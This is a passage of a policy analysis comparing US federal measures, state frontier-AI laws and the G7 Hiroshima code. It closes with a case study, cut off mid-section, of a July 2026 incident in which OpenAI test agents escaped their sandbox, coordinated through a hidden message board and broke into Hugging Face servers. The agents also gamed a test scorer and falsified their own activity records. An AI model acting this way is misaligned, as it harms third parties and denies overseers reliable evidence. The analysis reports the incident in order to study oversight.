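EU law may not cover a frontier model kept inside an American data centre, but US law easily could. Most of the leading developers are American, and Congress could regulate their training runs and their internal deployment of models (use inside the company, before or without public release) as well as the products they sell. By December 2026 it had passed no such law. Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complaining that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. President Donald Trump's administration relies on voluntary arrangements, while a few states have passed laws that bind developers.

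### What the federal government asks of developers

The administration set out its approach in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which treated American dominance of AI as "a national security imperative". The plan concentrated on faster innovation, more data centres and power, and American leadership abroad. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and recommended research into controlling AI systems. The plan gave instructions only to federal agencies, so developers that ignored it faced no penalty under it.

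Officials grew more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. This helped change minds in the White House, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI and security. Under the order, a developer can give federal agencies a powerful new model to test for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The agencies also help choose those partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

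Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises him, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release, as CyberScoop reported in *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

The order applies only to models that reach a certain level on a classified test of hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that agencies including the National Security Agency had until 1 August to develop that test. The order does not define the models it covers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Sacks understood it to cover only models with a marked jump in cyber capabilities. A model that was no better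 at hacking than its predecessor, but much better at deceiving its developer, could therefore escape review.

A developer that refuses to take part breaks no law, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. But the legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, published on Mondaq, suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, the main developers had already agreed to federal testing: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before the order appeared. OpenAI responded to the order by calling for compulsory tests.

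On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the accord's four layers of control in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports.

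Unlike the June order, the Accord covers training and dangers other than hacking. But it creates no regulatory requirement, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it only "morally binding". A signatory that breaks its commitments faces embarrassment but no penalty under the Accord. The Accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

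The first deadlines were set on 3 December. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. This is faster than any legislature could have moved, but it gave the companies four weeks to hire auditors for work that has no agreed standard.

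The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set such standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. If rivals agree to slow down, a court may treat them as a cartel. A statute requiring all of them to slow down would remove that problem.

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In federal usage, the term now covers both a chatbot that helps people find government services and a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds. The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is therefore a task force on AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director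 Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

The Force has no power over developers. Its charter leaves the management of risk mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Its members are to review AI-related risks and the government's current mechanisms for reporting hacks and other incidents, and to recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. Their report will also assess what responsibility the federal government should have over AI, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

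### Export controls as an emergency brake

In June 2026 the administration also used export controls against Anthropic's models. Unlike the measures above, export controls are compulsory. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Under the Act, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends an item abroad or shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation normally needed for a new regulation, and the Act makes the decision hard to challenge in court. A deliberate violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

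Few safety regulators anywhere can act that quickly or that severely, and the episode is evidence that the federal government has some means of acting against a model. But export officials have to decide who may have access to a technology, not whether it is safe. Export controls can cut off foreign customers and complicate the work of foreign employees. They give no general authority to stop a training run by American staff or to make a company improve its safeguards, and a model that escaped its developer's control would be just as dangerous if all its users had been American. The 2018 Act also contains no safety test that a developer could pass to have the restriction lifted.

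Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had used a different power against the same company, labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued. Tom's Hardware links this dispute to a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that early access to models could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Someone who thinks the government was right to intervene in June could still share that worry, because without a published standard, a developer cannot know which conduct will bring a restriction, and outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a political one.

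### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips that would cross the EU threshold in under three days would take about 29 days to cross California's.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. SB 53 covers internal deployment more clearly than the EU's rules do, because the duty applies whether or not anyone sells the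 model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people able to know about an unreleased model.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's text. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office for frontier AI within its financial regulator.

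| | California, SB 53 (as enacted) | New York, RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties apply | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As in California |
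| Internal deployment | Framework must cover it; summaries go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Framework must cover it |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

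Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, which requires independent audits of compliance every year from 2028, according to *United States*, a guide to the new rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but catching weak procedures also requires a competent auditor and a suitable standard to measure them against. California took up the question of auditor competence in autumn 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a process for validating AI auditors. The Accord's signatories could benefit from such a process, because they have to find auditors before there is an agreed way to check that an auditor is competent and not just accommodating.

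Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### A catastrophe that begins at 50 deaths

SB 53 counts a harm as catastrophic only if a frontier model contributes to it in one of three ways. The first is by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is by evading the control of its developer or user. The third covers loss of control directly, which few laws anywhere do.

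Human extinction by any of these routes would meet the definition because it would kill more than 50 people. But the law sets no stricter requirements or higher maximum penalty for extinction risks than for risks of 51 deaths. If one developer failed to assess a model that could help a terrorist kill 60 people, and another failed to assess a model that might escape permanently and kill everyone, the attorney general could seek at most $1 million for either violation. A court may consider the severity of the violation when setting a penalty within that cap.

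The low threshold is defensible because smaller disasters may reveal the weaknesses that would cause a larger one, while a law that applied only to extinction would never produce a case, report or investigation to learn from. But SB 53 lacks a second level with stronger duties. A legislature could add one, for example by requiring an outside body to approve the containment of any model that can copy itself and evade shutdown before a company may use it.

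The "single incident" requirement also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as the slow failure of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes. The definition omits irreversible concentration of power unless it comes about through one of the listed acts. It also excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government, which might be the body best placed to concentrate power with AI.

The penalties would not deter a large company. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $600 million.

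Disclosure can still do some good. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, which makes a once-voluntary promise enforceable. A state official who reads in a quarterly summary that a company has handed most of its safety checks to its own AI can alert the legislature or the press. Engineers may also argue more successfully for a delay if the company has publicly committed to one. But disclosure helps only if someone has the time and power to act on it. California's emergency office cannot order a company to stop using a model, and the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change with its reasons.

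California's law is also weak on near misses. Loss of control of a model, or the theft or escape of its weights, counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. If a model copied itself to someone else's server without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it to California, but the EU's Code would require a report within five days.

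### The attempts to override state law

Even these modest laws have met opposition in Washington. Supporters of a single national rule first tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

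None of this repealed a state law. Under the US Constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but an order to the president's own officials does not. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, said in a draft statement that a federal regulatory scheme also overrides state laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

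Pressure on states has done more to weaken or block their AI laws than legal arguments have. After xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its broad AI law, the state replaced it with a narrower one before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill with thresholds like California's. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since unseated a senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

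The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would have replaced the core of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. In November Trahan, one of its two sponsors, changed this to a "floor", which would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to her revisions.

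One can favour strong rules and still want them to be federal. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes in the same post, argues that developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce with national security implications, so a federal law should replace state ones. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia himself would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. The objection is to removing state rules before federal ones exist. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a proposed three-year freeze on state laws.

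### The case for restraint, and the reply

The administration's best argument is that if the United States slows down alone, China, a less scrupulous rival, may build powerful AI first. Who builds it first matters a great deal if AI becomes as powerful as its critics fear, so people can accept this argument without thinking AI is harmless. Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more dismissive, calling warnings of existential risk alarmist and saying the laboratories must take responsibility themselves, according to The Business Times.

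Another objection to state AI laws is their cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, makes the stronger argument that small firms are less able than large ones to afford the work of sorting out conflicting definitions.

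Distrust of fixed rules is also reasonable when a technology changes this fast. A statutory threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently. Officials can revise a classified benchmark in weeks, and the administration obtained dates from the Accord's signatories within about two months of the signing.

Critics accept more of the administration's argument than its rhetoric suggests. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he still wants binding rules. On 30 November he proposed compulsory risk assessments and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build a successor, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

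The American lead over China can also support the case for compulsory rules. Trump calls the lead "very big", and if he is right, a month of compulsory testing would hardly endanger it. The lead is also of little use if China can steal the models. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already taking model weights from American companies (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). A compulsory security standard would protect both the lead and the public. The administration has also been inconsistent about China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped by then.

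The argument about cost is weak against the frontier laws, because they exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their main duties and most of the 1,134 bills had nothing to do with extinction or loss of control. Washington has used official discretion instead of fixed rules, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that companies may come to prefer a statute.

The China argument is therefore a strong objection to an American halt that no other country joins, but a weak one to testing, reporting and security measures. It is also a reason to seek an agreement with Beijing, which a later section discusses.

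### The bills waiting for the new Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation programme for advanced AI, and would give the federal government new power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the lightest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. Hashim says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the voluntary system already works rather like a licence.

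The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public use. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight. That would let it forbid fully automated AI research, the process that most worries the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other duties would start only after 18 months. If AI models' ability to complete long cyber tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about twelvefold by then.

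The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would forbid superintelligence in the older, narrower sense of the word, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with more than about 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would cover many models that already have ordinary commercial uses, so this is the hardest of the four bills to defend unless one thinks the danger is both large and close.

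None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The November elections improved the bills' chances by giving Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Trump could veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects narrower measures to pass first, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, perhaps attached to a spending or defence bill that the president cannot easily veto.

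### American answers to the six questions

| | Federal measures | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Mainly cyber attacks under the June order; the Accord adds biological and chemical threats and models that break into other systems | Mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised AI, and evasion of human control, with no separate treatment of extinction |
| When do duties begin? | There are no legal duties; the Accord's promises cover training, and the June order's tests come shortly before release | While a large developer is still training or internally using a model, though the public report on it is due only at release |
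| Who checks? | Federal testers, if the company agrees, and auditors that the company hires | The developer, plus outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Who can stop development? | Nobody under the voluntary measures; export controls can restrict foreign access to a model | Only the developer; a state can fine it for breaking the law |
| Who is bound? | Nobody by law; six companies by their own promise | Large developers within reach of the state's courts |
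| Does it keep pace? | Officials can change the tests quickly, and can drop them just as quickly | Companies must update their frameworks, but legislators have to amend the thresholds and penalties |

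## The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty, court or inspectors, so its agreements bind a company only if a member writes them into its own law. Its leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October 2023 they announced a voluntary code of conduct and eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, according to the National Law Review. The code adds practical steps to the principles.

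The code drew heavily on promises that leading AI companies had already made to President Joe Biden's administration, according to Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI (Kraus, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, 2025). It therefore probably added little to what the largest developers had offered.

### What developers should do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. Some concern matters such as watermarks, personal data and technical standards, and several are relevant to extreme risks.

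Action 1 covers risk assessment. Developers should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks" throughout a system's life, both before and after release. They should test at several checkpoints, combine their own tests with independent ones, and keep records that allow someone to trace their decisions later. The code lists seven kinds of danger to look for:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
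- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harm to health or safety, including through control of physical systems;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to society and individuals, such as discrimination;
- threats to democratic values and human rights;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction of harm.

Developers need attend to these only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that one of them does not apply.

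The code does not use the term "loss of control". The fourth item comes closest, since a model that can copy itself and train successors has two of the abilities that would make it hard to stop. But the list has no entry for deceiving overseers or resisting being switched off, which a model could do without copying itself. The EU's Code of Practice, written two years later, covers all of this by name. The scale of harm in the G7 code is also too small for existential risk. The last item describes a chain reaction that "could affect up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire ...".

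The code's introduction goes further and states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this would rule out building any system with a serious chance of escaping human control. But the code does not define "substantial", and each developer decides whether its own system poses such risks.

The provisions on incidents are even looser. Under action 2, companies should watch for misuse and faults after release, and the G7 encourages them to reward outsiders who report problems. Under action 4, they should "work towards" sharing information with governments, researchers and one another, including information about unintended dangerous capabilities. The code sets no deadline, doesn't define an incident and names no authority to receive reports. Action 4 also covers "attempts by AI actors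 to circumvent safeguards". In the OECD vocabulary on which the code builds, AI actors are the people and organisations that develop or use AI, not AI agents.

Under Action 8, developers should "prioritize" research on safety and security, but the action doesn't specify an amount or a share of their budget. Its examples include privacy, bias, misinformation, the protection of children and the climate, but not research on how to supervise or contain a very capable system. A company could therefore spend its whole safety budget on filtering misinformation and still claim to have followed the action.

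The code is stronger on timing and security. It applies from the design stage onwards, so it covers models in internal use more clearly than the EU's Act does. Action 6 calls for limits on access to the weights of unreleased models and a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. However, action 3 calls for public reports only on "new significant releases".

### The OECD's questionnaire

In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and standard-setting body made up mostly of wealthy democracies, launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. The framework is a questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. An organisation describes its practices in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, and the OECD publishes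 the answers in full under the organisation's name.

Thirteen companies committed themselves at the framework's launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and the other seven were Japanese. Meta and xAI were not among the thirteen. The OECD published 19 reports that April and had published 25 by the time it analysed the first round. By 2 October 2026 it had published 31 under a revised framework.

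Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune sur les enjeux*, relaying the French newspaper *Le Monde*, states that 56 companies joined the Hiroshima process in May 2026. Only 31 reports have been published, so joining is apparently separate from filing a report.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier AI. First-round participants included advisory firms and educational institutions as well as technology companies, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD announcement reprinted by EACCNY. The 2026 revision simplified the process, partly to attract small and medium-sized firms. Reporting may help a small company win customers' trust, but for existential risk, one missing frontier developer matters more than a dozen new participants that could never train a frontier model.

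Nobody is responsible for checking whether participants' answers are true. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD lists participants on its website but says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification. It also warns that taking part does not mean complying with any other set of rules.

Suppose a company writes in such a report that it tests every major model for the ability to copy itself, brings in outside testers, and delays a release if the risk is too high. Readers learn that the company recognises the danger, and they can check whether its competitors mention it. The company has also made a public claim that a whistleblower could contradict. But readers do not learn how often the newest model succeeded in copying itself, whether the testers saw a version without safeguards, or how much risk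 the company considers too high. The report's questions concern practices and policies, so a company can answer them all without giving the results for any particular model.

Better questions would solve only part of this problem, because some of the missing facts are unsafe to publish. Detailed results from testing a model's biological weapons capabilities could help an attacker, as could an honest account of weaknesses in a company's containment. Under the EU's rules, developers send such material to the AI Office in confidence. The G7 has no equivalent office, and public reports will always give less information about the most dangerous capabilities than about others.

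### From Kananaskis to Evian, and the statement of October 2026

The leaders' interest in these risks faded soon after the framework began. In June 2025 they met at Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity*. Kraus found that the word "safety" appears "exactly zero times" in it. The main concerns the leaders raised in it were strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology. According to the Italian institute IAI, they still called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" that supports national security. But their main projects were a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help smaller firms adopt it, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) noted in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

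Kraus attributes the shift chiefly to the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". He also points to European governments that feared falling behind. A lack of attention to technology had little to do with it. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that digital matters accounted for 47% of all the commitments in the leaders' declarations at Kananaskis, a higher share than at earlier summits.

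Risk returned to the G7's agenda in 2026, first at the digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May. The ministers acknowledged in their declaration (G7, 2026) that criminals and other hostile groups might use AI for hacking or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They attributed other risks to causes such as "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The ministers, including the American representative, praised the revised reporting framework and promised to discuss how to make different risk assessment methods easier to compare.

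The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, from 15 to 17 June. Their main concern was access to American models, after the export controls on Anthropic a few days earlier. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for approved countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the talks on the last day. At those talks, French President Emmanuel Macron said regulation had become "imperative", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*).

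The G7's main economic text, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), shows little of that urgency. In its one paragraph on frontier models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities, including the effects on jobs, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. The statement mentions neither the Hiroshima process nor loss of control. The leaders were more specific about children in a separate text, the *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where they urged providers to switch on protective settings by default when young people use chatbots.

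The clearest change came on 20 October, when the digital ministers met again online. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a chair's statement that names unintended behaviour by frontier models as a possible path to loss of control. In May the ministers had written only of design flaws and vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two meetings (see the next section), but the report does not link the attack to the new wording.

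The October statement created no duties. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take before and after release, and agreed on the need for a common approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work if a serious development in frontier AI quickly affected several policy areas, but did not decide to create one. Responsibility is currently split among four groups, which deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs. In an emergency, a standing group of senior officials would save days of working out whom to call.

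The statement also attributes the view that the risks of frontier AI are inherently global to the French presidency alone. Some members may have been unwilling to endorse that view. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, so the high-level group's future will depend heavily on the US government.

### What a voluntary code is good for

The best defence of the code is that governments with very different views of regulation could all accept it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the wider package the first of its kind agreed by the G7's democratic leaders, and a promising sign of alignment. The code has outlasted a change of government in Washington. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU had joined the Friends Group, whose members support the process. A shared list of dangers is also useful, because officials in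 Tokyo and Ottawa can compare two companies' answers only if both answered the same questions.

Reporting can also improve a company internally. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says participants told the organisers that they had benefited in this way. This is plausible, since a company that has to describe who can delay a release may discover that it hasn't clearly given anyone that authority. But reporting is voluntary, so the evidence comes from companies that are likely to be more careful, and a reckless developer can decline to take part.

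The G7 presented the code as a stopgap while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The EU's AI Act has since made several of the code's steps compulsory, which suggests that voluntary measures can become law. But in late 2023, around the time they endorsed the code, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead of binding EU rules on general-purpose models. Some governments evidently saw a voluntary code as an alternative to legislation.

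Critics object that the code has no sanctions, inspectors or Chinese participation. The lack of sanctions and inspectors is more serious because it affects even the companies that take part. A developer that skips a test to beat a rival to market faces no penalty under the code, and the rival knows this. China's absence matters less for a transparency scheme than for a limit on development, since a report from OpenAI is useful to Japan whether or not a Chinese company files one. Bitter nevertheless sees China's absence as the unanswered question about the G7's claim to speak for the world.

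The G7's small membership also has advantages. Most leading developers are based in G7 countries, which already cooperate on security. Shamir and Khullar therefore proposed joint research on testing, coordinated disclosure by companies and shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, none of which requires China's consent. The ministers took up information sharing sixteen months later but still made no binding commitment.

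### The code's answers to the six questions

1. Which risks does it cover? Mass-casualty weapons, cyber attacks and self-replicating models are on the list. Loss of control is not, although the ministers' chair named it in October 2026, and nothing in the code addresses extinction.

2. When do its duties begin? There are no legal duties. The recommended steps start at the design stage, but public reporting is tied to major releases.

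3. Who checks? Nobody. The OECD publishes and analyses companies' answers without verifying them.

4. Who can stop development? Only the developer.

5. Whom does it bind? No one. By October 2026, 31 organisations had chosen to report under the revised framework.

6. Does it keep pace with the technology? The G7 can amend the code without going through a parliament, and the OECD revised its questionnaire within sixteen months. But it only encourages companies to update their reports once a year, by which time the models they describe may be several generations old.

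## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The damage was limited and far from an existential catastrophe. But the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the G7 code had all taken effect by then, so the attack is a real case for checking what each required.

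### The attack and the missed warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and got into Hugging Face with the help of users' login details they found online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

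An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
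| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
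| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had its first warning about six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Poor internal communication was part of the problem. The leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May.

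OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this attack, so the result is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

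METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had worked out the answers by other means, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. They therefore looked for ways to make an illegitimate answer appear legitimate, and some falsified parts of their own activity records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

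OpenAI's figures support the point about impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

METR's account is more worrying than the original one because an agent that alters the record of its own work, unlike one that only steals test answers, interferes with the evidence people would use to correct it. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, but others refused to take part.

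The researchers took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from their review. The evidence about the agents is therefore fairly strong, but outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI for information about its own conduct.

### Did OpenAI have to tell Brussels?

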